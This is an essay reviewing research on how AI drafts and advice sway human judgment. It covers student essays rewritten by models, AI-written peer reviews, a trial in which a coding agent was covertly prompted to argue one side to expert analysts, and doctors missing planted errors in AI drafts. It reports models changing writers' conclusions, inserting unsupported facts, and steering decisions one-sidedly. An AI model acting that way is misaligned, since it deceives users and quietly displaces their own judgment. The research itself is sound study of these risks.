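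The researchers measured changes in meaning with text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, used as coordinates, that places texts with similar content close together. The researchers reduced these coordinates to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, pointed in roughly the same direction, and ended in a region that contained no student's essay.

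The researchers report that this happened even when they asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. This is the finding that matters most for court rules that allow judges to use AI only to polish their own text, but it is weaker than it sounds. The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", and one would expect large changes from a request to rewrite.

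The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to polishing, and it produced much smaller changes. Without the expert's feedback, GPT-5 mini's edits moved the essays by about 0.05 on one embedding scale under the grammar prompt and by 0.24 under the "minimal" one. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so combining it with a request to fix the grammar gives the model conflicting instructions. With a second embedding model, the shift from GPT-5 mini's grammar edits was 0.042 with the feedback and 0.013 without it. A plain request to correct grammar therefore probably changes an essay's content only a little on average. All three models were small, cheap ones that newer systems have overtaken, and a better model may change the content less.

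But an average can hide an important change, because a few words can reverse a text's meaning while barely changing its embedding. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit kept "not ready" but reversed the reason for it, so the sentence no longer makes sense. It also turned a tentative objection into a matter of timing. The equivalent in a ruling would be a denial whose stated reasons support an award.

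A second student's essay argued that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added "in the near term", a limit the student had not set.

### One essay revised twice

The clearest case of a changed conclusion is an essay about self-driving cars. It opens with a crash in which friends of the student's roommate swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The student then weighed human error against the unreliability of computers, acknowledged that self-driving cars would help people with disabilities, and ended up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. The first draft took no clear position on what society should do.

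After reading the expert's feedback, the student took a position. The revised essay says that society should not popularize self-driving cars because they would make travellers less mindful, eliminate jobs and handle weather poorly.

GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision of the same draft, also supplied the missing position, but a different one. It wrote, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", and recommended a cautious, phased introduction, while keeping the student's refusal to buy such a car. Someone comparing this version with the first draft might see nothing wrong, because the draft was ambivalent and the model kept its wariness. Only the student's own revision shows that the student, when pressed to choose, took the opposite side.

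The model also changed the facts. The student had written that the road was slippery and that tiredness, distraction and alcohol affect drivers in general. In its revision, the model wrote that the road was icy and that impaired judgment and a lapse of attention had partly caused this crash, two claims the student had not made. If a model changed a draft ruling in this way, the ruling would contain a new finding of fact with no evidence behind it, in a sentence that reads like a tidier version of the original.

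When given the lighter prompts for this essay, grammar and "minimal", GPT-5 mini kept the student's wariness and did not endorse further development. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they give examples and do not count how many of the 86 essays were affected. Several of the other essays they print in full stayed on the same side after editing. To measure how often these edits reversed a writer's position, human readers would need to compare each draft with its revision.

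### What machine measures of meaning miss

Embeddings depend on wording as well as content, so they cannot replace those readers. The models changed the essays' style a great deal. Their general revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, whereas the students' own revisions usually changed each part of speech by less than 5%. This shared style must account for some of the long, parallel arrows.

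Automatic classifiers of opinion have a similar weakness. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a program that rewrites social media posts until a classifier labels their stance differently. In one case, the label for a post about the limits of 3D printing changed from "against" to "in favour", although the rewritten version kept every factual claim. Human reviewers agreed that the rewritten posts they examined had the same core meaning. The classifier in that case was older and simpler than GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o misclassified the essays about money. But heavy users' essays contained more expert opinion and statistics and less personal experience, and a classifier could misclassify an impersonal tone as a neutral position.

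People also find it hard to tell a change of wording from a change of meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language technology researchers checked 282 factual claims that a model had been told to rewrite without changing their meaning. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. The claims were short, so the result may not apply to an essay or a ruling, where meaning can shift in many more places. Still, it suggests that an adjudicator who checks a polished ruling for changes of substance could miss some that a colleague would catch.

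### Peer reviews written with AI

Students and paid participants have little at stake, and professionals might be more careful. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore looked at reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers recommend whether to accept a paper and give reasons, so a review resembles a ruling more than an essay about happiness does. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but detection software classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated.

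The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that, according to the software, had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference of 0.3 is small on a scale that runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point and its results section as 10%, but neither figure matches these averages.

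The reasons differed more. The researchers had a language model pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. Their counts convert to the following shares of reviews:

| Point raised in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Limited generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
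| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

The AI reviews differed from the human ones in their choice of criteria, and therefore in framing, even though the average verdict was nearly the same. A conference that monitored only its scores would have seen very little of this difference.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI reviews were more favorable because their papers were better, but the reviewers may still have differed. Those who broke the rule may have been busier, less expert in the paper's subject or less interested in it, and such reviewers might give slightly higher scores and say less about clarity even without AI. Some may have chosen the score themselves and had the model write only the justification. The detection software also makes mistakes, and may flag some kinds of human writing more often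 than others.

To isolate the model's effect, the conference would have to assign reviewers at random to work with or without AI. Likewise, an appeals office could not isolate the effect of a drafting tool just by comparing officers who use it with colleagues who avoid it.

### Shared style and shared conclusions

Texts written with the same few models also tend to resemble one another. In the study of essays about money, the heavy users' texts clustered tightly in the embedding space, while the unaided writers' texts spread widely. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write on culturally specific topics with and without an assistant's suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and saved the Americans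 more effort. The researchers say the suggestions changed what people wrote as well as how they wrote it, but a change in cultural detail is quite different from a change in a decision.

The essays on self-driving cars provide slight evidence that AI rewrites converge on similar conclusions. For at least five of the six essays that the paper prints in full, one or more of GPT-5 mini's longer rewrites recommends introducing the technology gradually or in stages. None of the five first drafts proposed this, and their writers ranged from enthusiasts to firm opponents. The recommendation would be easy to accept, probably because it is a sensible compromise. But six essays that researchers picked to illustrate their results are weak evidence for a general claim.

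If this kind of convergence extends to decisions, it would matter more in an appeals office than in a newspaper. Adjudicators who write alone make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across a caseload or come to light when two similar cases end differently. If adjudicators all started with drafts from the same system, they could make the same mistake every time, and their consistent rulings would look like a sign of quality.

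### How people edit a finished AI text

Most of the writers discussed so far produced text with a model or gave it their own text. An adjudicator with a draft ruling instead edits the model's text. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied this task in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, using 45 published scientific abstracts and an AI-generated counterpart to each with similar content. In an earlier experiment, people with relevant expertise were randomly assigned to edit either published or AI-generated abstracts, and only some were told whether a human or an AI had written the text. The researchers analysed 869 editing sessions keystroke by keystroke.

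Before editing, the AI abstracts made it clearer who did what in each sentence, and the human ones were more coherent as a whole. These differences remained after an average of about 300 edits per session. This is anchoring on a text's style and organization. Both versions reported the same research, so the experiment could not detect whether editors would also adopt a draft's conclusion.

The payment scheme also encouraged editors to stay close to the draft. They earned a reward if at least two reviewers accepted the edited abstract after comparing it with the original. Adjudicators are supposed to be free to discard a draft, but they would have a similar incentive if their managers tracked how often their rulings departed from the drafts.

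When editors with at least a master's degree were told that an abstract came from AI, the share of their editing that restructured it fell by about 16 percentage points, and the share that only substituted words or phrases rose by about 19. Disclosing the source of human abstracts had roughly the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labelling a draft as AI-generated will lead to deeper revision. Replacing words would not restore the claimant's transfer request to the ruling or change the question it addresses.

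## A randomized trial of expert analysts working with an AI agent

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran a randomized trial with experts doing a professional task from start to finish. All 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, and then made a policy recommendation. Unlike the essay writers in the earlier experiments, these analysts could check the agent's output against data and had to reach a decision.

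### The farm advisory programme

The client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an optional advisory service for its member farms. Its board wants to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the trial by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the board would want to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Each participant played the lead analyst and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

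The data came from farms that had chosen for themselves whether to join. Farms that volunteer for advice probably differ from those that don't, so an analyst cannot simply compare the two groups. Several choices have to be made along the way, and the trial concentrated on four of them, plus the recommendation. Turner reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
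| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Yield per hectare shows whether the land produces more, but a farm can raise it by spending heavily on fertiliser, which yield per unit of cost would reveal. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled and other farms after correcting for recorded differences such as size. If enrolled farms also had some unrecorded advantage, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the service. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time, which removes the effect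 of any fixed advantage, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the service.

The last two analytical choices depend on what the board cares about. An estimate for the full membership is suited to deciding whether to extend the service, but it requires assumptions about farms that never joined. Weighting by production measures the effect on the cooperative's total output, whereas weighting farms equally gives a smallholder as much influence on the result as a large estate.

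### What the agent could and could not do

For each participant, the researchers tossed a coin for each of the five decisions to choose which side the agent would argue for. One analyst's agent might favour yield per hectare and ending the service, while another's favoured yield per hectare and extending it. The researchers assigned the sides through a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. According to KIberblick, the agent was also instructed in the prompt to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew or guessed that the agent had an assigned side.

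The agent could therefore influence analysts only through its arguments and its choice of what to tell them. It did so by "making the case for only one option", as the researchers put it, and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. As with the invented draft ruling, every argument could be sound and the analyst would still hear only one side.

In 77% of decisions, the agent also stated its preference before the participant had stated one, and the researchers think many participants had no opinion at that point. The trial is therefore closer to the case of a person who opens a draft before forming a view than to that of someone who has already studied the file.

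### The four registered estimates

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate. Each is a difference, in percentage points, caused by the agent's lean. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lean had no effect.

| What the agent's lean might change | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
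| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that goes against one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The first estimate, the flip rate that corresponds to the 86% follow rate, comes from roughly 200 decisions (50 people making four each). If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so the true margin may be somewhat wider, but no plausible margin would bring the effect near zero.

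The estimate for switching sides is perhaps the more surprising of the two large ones. When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they changed sides 60% of the time. The 53-point difference implies that they did so only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed, so the switching wasn't ordinary indecision. The 60% must come from fairly few decisions, though. If these were mainly decisions in which the participant spoke first, they made up at most 23% of the total, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of them. That leaves a couple of dozen decisions, which is enough to establish a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

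The other two estimates are inconclusive. If the tests were two-sided, the p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 35 points for the recommendation and about −5 to 51 points for recommending against one's own estimate. If the tests were one-sided, the intervals are wider. Both estimates are compatible with no effect and with a large one. Each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations than on analytical choices.

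### How the analysis decided the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the recommendation, the decision that mattered to the client, perhaps because analysts let the agent settle technical details but reached the conclusion themselves. But this offers limited reassurance, because the registered test of the recommendation measures only the effect of the fifth coin toss, which determined whether the agent was instructed to argue for extending or ending the service. The other four tosses were independent of the fifth, so their influence on the recommendation, however strong, averages out between the two groups and does not show up in the 17 points.

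An example with invented figures shows how that influence could work. The service raises yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 1%, because farmers who take the advice also buy more fertiliser. The board wants a gain of 3–4%. An analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare will find that the service clears the threshold and recommend extending it. An analyst whose agent suggested yield per unit of cost will find that it falls short and recommend ending it. In both cases the analyst has followed the evidence as they measured it, and the agent has not had to argue about the recommendation. The fifth coin toss then makes little difference, because the results already favour one recommendation.

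An exploratory analysis suggests that this happened in the trial. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations (about 41 out of 50) knowing only which side the agent had been assigned on each of the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time (about 30 out of 50). The prediction used no information about the analysts, such as their experience or their views on subsidies.

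This figure deserves more caution than the 72-point change. The researchers did not register it in advance, and predictions of this kind can look too accurate in a small sample. Four coin tosses have 16 possible combinations, so there were about three participants for each. A model that learned a separate rule for every combination, and was then scored on the same people, would get nearly three quarters of the recommendations right even if the leans had no effect. A simpler model would gain much less from chance. The direction of the result is still believable, because the analytical choices changed with the lean by 72 points and an analyst's estimate depends on those choices.

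If anything, random leans understate how much intermediate decisions can affect the result. Independent coin flips set the direction of each lean, so an agent would often push one choice towards a higher estimate and the next towards a lower one, and the two would partly cancel. A system with a consistent tendency, or an operator who wanted a particular answer, could push all four choices the same way. The person in charge would then see a series of reasonable technical suggestions and no argument for the conclusion. Findings of fact can shape the outcome of a ruling in a similar way. A reviewer who is on guard against being told what to decide could easily miss this influence, because the recommendation does follow from the analysis.

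### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the lean on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

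The analysts' accurate recall rules out the simplest explanation, that they clicked through the task without noticing what the agent was doing. They knew they had chosen yield per hectare and could give a reason. But they seem not to have known that they would probably have chosen the other measure, and given a different reason, if they had been randomly assigned to the other group. They could not have learned this from a single session, because the effect is visible only when many analysts' choices are compared.

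Part of the gap between 77% and 15% may have an innocent explanation. Arguments for difference-in-differences are standard in the field, and an analyst working alone might well have written the same ones, although near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way. People asked to justify a choice also usually give the arguments they accept without saying where they heard them. The estate agents in the study recounted by The Transmitter denied that the listing price had influenced them, which is a stronger kind of blindness than not mentioning an influence nobody had asked about.

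However, whether the omission is innocent makes no difference to someone reading the finished report. The cooperative's board would see a confident recommendation with competent reasons and a named expert behind it. Turner thinks the result suggests that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues conclude more broadly that a signature under a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence that somebody judged the matter independently.

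### Persuasion or deference

The researchers leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". There is a reasonable case that they were persuaded. Both options were defensible and the agent's arguments were honest, so an analyst who changed her mind after hearing them had not made a mistake. She also had some reason to give weight to the agent's preference itself. A capable colleague's preference for a method, after looking at the data, is normally weak evidence for it, and she had no way of knowing that the agent's preference had been decided by a coin flip.

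Most of these choices would apparently have gone the other way if the analysts had heard the opposite argument. Weighing a question requires hearing both sides, and the analysts mostly heard one, though they could have asked for the other. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks much more like deference than persuasion, although an analyst who thought hard and silently agreed would leave the same transcript.

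Disengagement can't account for everything, either. Participants neither took a side nor asked in 39% of decisions. Even if they followed the agent's lean in all of those, they must also have followed it in about 77% of the rest, where they were actively discussing the choice with the agent, to reach 86% overall, since (86 − 39) ÷ 61 is 0.77. This assumes that the 39% refers to the same four analytical decisions as the 86%.

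Experiments show that people will also follow an AI system's advice when it is bad. Nonalgorithmic reports that between 76% and 87% of participants in Sabour, Liu and colleagues' experiment described advisers that had secretly promoted worse options as helpful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced hard questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, people almost stopped declining and were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. This happened whether participants had asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped, but participants still declined far less often than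 those who had no AI.

None of these people were experts working in their own field, so the results don't establish that the causal analysts deferred. But they are relevant to the possibility that a fluent recommendation removes an analyst's initial doubt. On a judgment call, she should often start out unsure which option is better. Without that doubt, she may never compare the options, and she will still feel that she has made up her mind.

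The distinction between persuasion and deference matters little to the cooperative, because a coin flip decided most of the analysis either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because arguments for both sides would help someone persuaded by a one-sided case but would do little for someone who wasn't reading the arguments.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

The most important limit is that the researchers told the agent to advocate for one option. An ordinary agent might bring up the other option unprompted more often or argue less firmly for its preference, and people would then follow it less. The 86% is therefore an estimate of how far an honest advocate can move experts, not of how much Claude Code influences people in everyday use.

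Even without an assigned position, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent is not neutral. Even moderate influence from an agent with a consistent default would make separate analyses resemble each other. If unaided analysts split evenly on each of the four analytical choices, two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time (one in 16). If both worked with an agent that had the same default, and each followed it 86% of the time, they would match on all four about 33% of the time. This is only an illustration, because it uses the advocate's follow rate and treats the four choices as independent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus when many teams use the same model.

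The participants' expertise was also limited. They knew the methods but were new to farming and to this cooperative, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for Greenfields for a decade would probably have a firm opinion about whether yield per hectare was the right measure. However, experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could detect only large differences between subgroups, so this result is a reason to doubt that expertise protects strongly against the agent's influence, though expertise could still give some protection.

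All the analysts did the same task, using synthetic data for a fictional client. The flip rate could differ a lot in other settings. Other tasks might leave less room for argument, and an analyst who expected to defend the report before a real board might have asked more questions.

The timing of the registration is a smaller problem. The researchers filed their plan after the first 17 participants had begun, so in principle they could have adjusted it to fit early results. But an effect of 72 points does not depend on a convenient choice of analysis, and two of the four registered estimates were not significant, which one would not expect if the plan had been adjusted that way.

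### The analysts who worked without AI

Another group did the analysis without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious errors of method or code, compared with 6% among participants who had the agent. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65.

People were not randomly assigned to this group, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the agent caused. Those who worked alone may have been less skilled or less motivated. The agent probably helped somewhat, since the gap is so wide and agents write and check code well.

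This complicates the advice to keep AI away from judgment calls. An employer who took the agent away might get more independent choices about weighting, but also more analyses that are wrong. The agent's skill at coding may also help explain the follow rate. An analyst who sees it write correct code for half an hour has good reason to trust its code, and may naturally extend that trust to its opinion on whether large farms should count for more, even though being good at code is hardly evidence about what a cooperative ought to value.

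### Twenty professionals thinking aloud

A trial that records choices shows little about what experts do while an agent works. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company think aloud as they worked. Each had 30 minutes to use an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a task the company had used in hiring data scientists. They then completed a survey and an interview that tested whether they understood what they had produced. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own data science skills and experience.

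The task was to build a model predicting which employees would leave. As the instructions stated, the data did not record who had left, so whoever built the model had to define a proxy for leaving. Working alone, the agent typically defined likely leavers by variables such as their working patterns, then used the same variables to predict them. Such a model has a measured accuracy above 90% but provides no information about who actually leaves, because it is predicting its own definition, a problem statisticians call label leakage.

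Experts scrutinised the agent more than novices did. The four people who both directed the method themselves and made substantive criticisms of the output were all experts. Novices more often pasted the whole brief into the agent and skimmed what came back. Experts averaged 51% on the questions about their own work, against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents at once and said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

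Despite the extra scrutiny, the flaw mostly went unnoticed. Of the 15 notebooks with a working model, 11 had label leakage, and none of the participants who wrote them (four experts and seven novices) noticed. Only two participants spotted or deliberately avoided it, both experienced in data science. Nobody had told this agent to favour anything, so the study offers some evidence that people also accept an agent's default on an intermediate decision, in this case the definition of a leaver. The study had no comparison group whose agent defined leavers differently, so it is unclear how many participants would have made the same mistake alone.

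Expertise changed how people worked in one study but did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in the other. Different samples probably explain much of this apparent disagreement. Ma and colleagues compared data scientists with designers, some of whom had almost no relevant experience, while everyone in the farm trial already practised causal inference. The tasks also differed. Careful checking can expose leakage because it is an error, but it would find nothing wrong with choosing yield per hectare, which is a good measure.

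Closer scrutiny also meant less finished work. Participants with high understanding completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for the others. One expert data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but finished only an eighth of the notebook. This participant also described something close to anchoring, saying "I am more involved in what the AI has produced now" than in the original idea.

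Self-reports were unreliable here too. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually are when they delegate to AI, and the researchers later rated how involved they had actually been. Seven of the twelve novices had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. Experts were more accurate, and their errors were more often understatements. The first rating was about participants' usual work, so an unfamiliar task may explain part of the mismatch. Participants who trusted AI more were also much more confident in their work, although graders rated it no better.

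Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which is fair given that they studied 20 people from one company for half an hour each. In an additional test that is especially relevant to reviewing drafts, they gave participants a flawed analysis to evaluate without any AI. More than half caught most of the errors that were visible in the text itself, and 70% objected when the analysis wrongly excluded people who did not use the product under study. Hardly anyone caught the errors that required checking a claim against the evidence. None of the 20 participants noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were practically zero.

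## Professionals checking AI drafts that contain errors or leave things out

Researchers can count how many people miss a known error in a draft, but they can't do this for judgment calls like those in the farm trial, where neither option was wrong. Most experiments that count missed errors have used doctors, because many medical questions have a right answer or something close to one.

An editor who keeps a false statement from the draft makes an error of commission, and one who fails to add something the draft left out makes an error of omission. Suppose the draft in the invented appeal said the resignation came five days after the cut in hours, when the file shows five weeks, and also left out the request for a transfer. An adjudicator who signed it unchanged would make both errors. Checking each sentence of the draft against the file would expose the wrong interval but not the missing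 request, so omissions ought to be harder to catch. Few experiments have counted the two kinds of error separately.

### Doctors editing replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Two made false statements, one by misspelling the name of a medication and the other by giving outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave generic advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication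 of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 7 and 9 sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least four doctors therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so edits alone don't show that a draft was checked properly.

Only one doctor caught all four errors. This overstates the problem, because a single miss was enough to rule a doctor out. Someone who catches each error 35% of the time, independently of the others, will catch all four only 1.5% of the time. The detection rates for individual errors are more informative, and they are also poor.

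The results don't show that omissions were harder to catch. Five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis, and at most seven noticed each of the other errors, so they were poor at spotting false statements too. With 20 doctors and two errors of each kind, the experiment could only have detected a very large difference. The division between omissions and false statements is also rough, since the reply about stomach viruses both left out the emergency and gave false reassurance.

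A bigger limitation is that no group wrote replies without AI. Some doctors would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach virus on their own, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused. It does show that doctors often failed to remove errors when they reviewed the drafts. Of the 20 doctors, 19 found the drafts helpful and 15 thought they were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors made by a more reliable drafting system, though fewer faulty replies could still be sent overall. For example, if errors fell from 20% of drafts to 5% and the share that reviewers caught fell from a half to a tenth, faulty replies would fall from 10% to 4.5%. Reviewers would then be catching errors in only 0.5% of drafts, down from 10%.

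An earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2024) in The Lancet Digital Health included the missing comparison. They had GPT-4 draft answers to 100 hypothetical patient questions, and six radiation oncologists edited the drafts. They then compared the content of the edited replies with the AI drafts and with replies written unaided. If a topic is common in unaided replies but rare in edited ones, the draft probably led the editors to leave it out, so this design can reveal omissions that nobody planted. TechTarget reports that the researchers thought clinicians were still needed to add instructions for patients. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might include those instructions itself.

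Doctors often ignore AI drafts when they are free to. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes low adoption in real-world pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft they used. This is compatible with the experiment by Biro and colleagues, whose participants had to deal with every draft. A doctor who discards most drafts may still miss an error in one she keeps, and the pilots' edit counts don't measure how often that happened.

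### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

A randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives better evidence that wrong advice causes wrong answers. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that the doctors could consult or ignore. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

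Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group had good advice on three of the six cases. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on those cases, compared with 14.4 points overall.

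This gap is analogous to a flip rate, and it is much smaller than the 72 points for the farm analysts. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the doctors could leave the advice unread and the tasks have little in common.

All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course clearly did not make them immune to wrong advice, and the trial can't show whether it helped at all because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the results don't show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

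*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

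| Radiologists | Correct rating after a right suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped the radiologists, unlike in the farm trial, where there were no errors to recognise. But even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

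Bad advice also misleads doctors when they think it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. An adjudicator who revises a clerk's draft could be misled in the same way.

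### Reasons and citations

Draft rulings usually contain reasons and cite authorities, and both seem to make wrong advice harder to resist. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which Song and colleagues (2026) had ten readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written rationales from OpenAI models. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 71% higher when its rationale was of higher quality. In one case the model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and persuasively explained how the scan fitted it. Four out of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

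*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found a similar pattern with citations. When the AI's answer came with a source that supported it, the physicians adopted correct recommendations more often (77%, compared with 34% without such a source) and resisted incorrect ones far less often (35%, compared with 92%).

Neither result proves that the reasons or citations caused the acceptance. Song and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the rationales, and a wrong diagnosis with a convincing rationale may often resemble the right one. In the citation study, participants judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more leniently.

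### Draft radiology reports

Editing an AI-drafted radiology report is probably the closest medical equivalent to revising a draft ruling, because the radiologist examines the evidence, changes a finished text and signs it. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had three readers report on 20 chest CT scans. The researchers had GPT-4 prepare drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors in half of them, including false findings and omissions of real ones. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An experienced radiologist counted an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with AI drafts and 0.38 without.

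This is the most encouraging result on this subject, but the evidence is weak. A rough calculation from the published averages, treating the 59 reports as independent, puts the effect of AI drafts between 0.45 fewer and 0.23 more errors per report. An increase of 0.23 on a base of 0.38 would be serious, so the study does not show that accuracy held up. Four of the seven researchers also work part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology.

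In the condition without AI, the readers also edited a draft, a standard template in which every finding is normal. For a patient with any abnormality, that template is seriously incomplete.

Acosta and colleagues planted errors of both kinds but did not report separately how many of each went uncorrected. Their interface highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so it would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missed ones. Even so, a draft that misses a finding tends to contain a sentence that a radiologist can check against the scan, because the template includes statements such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung). The draft ruling in the invented appeal contains no sentence stating that the claimant never asked for a transfer, so its omission is harder to find than most omissions in a radiology report.

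Evidence that concerns only omissions comes from research on older software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found when working unaided. Lack of skill therefore cannot explain the misses.

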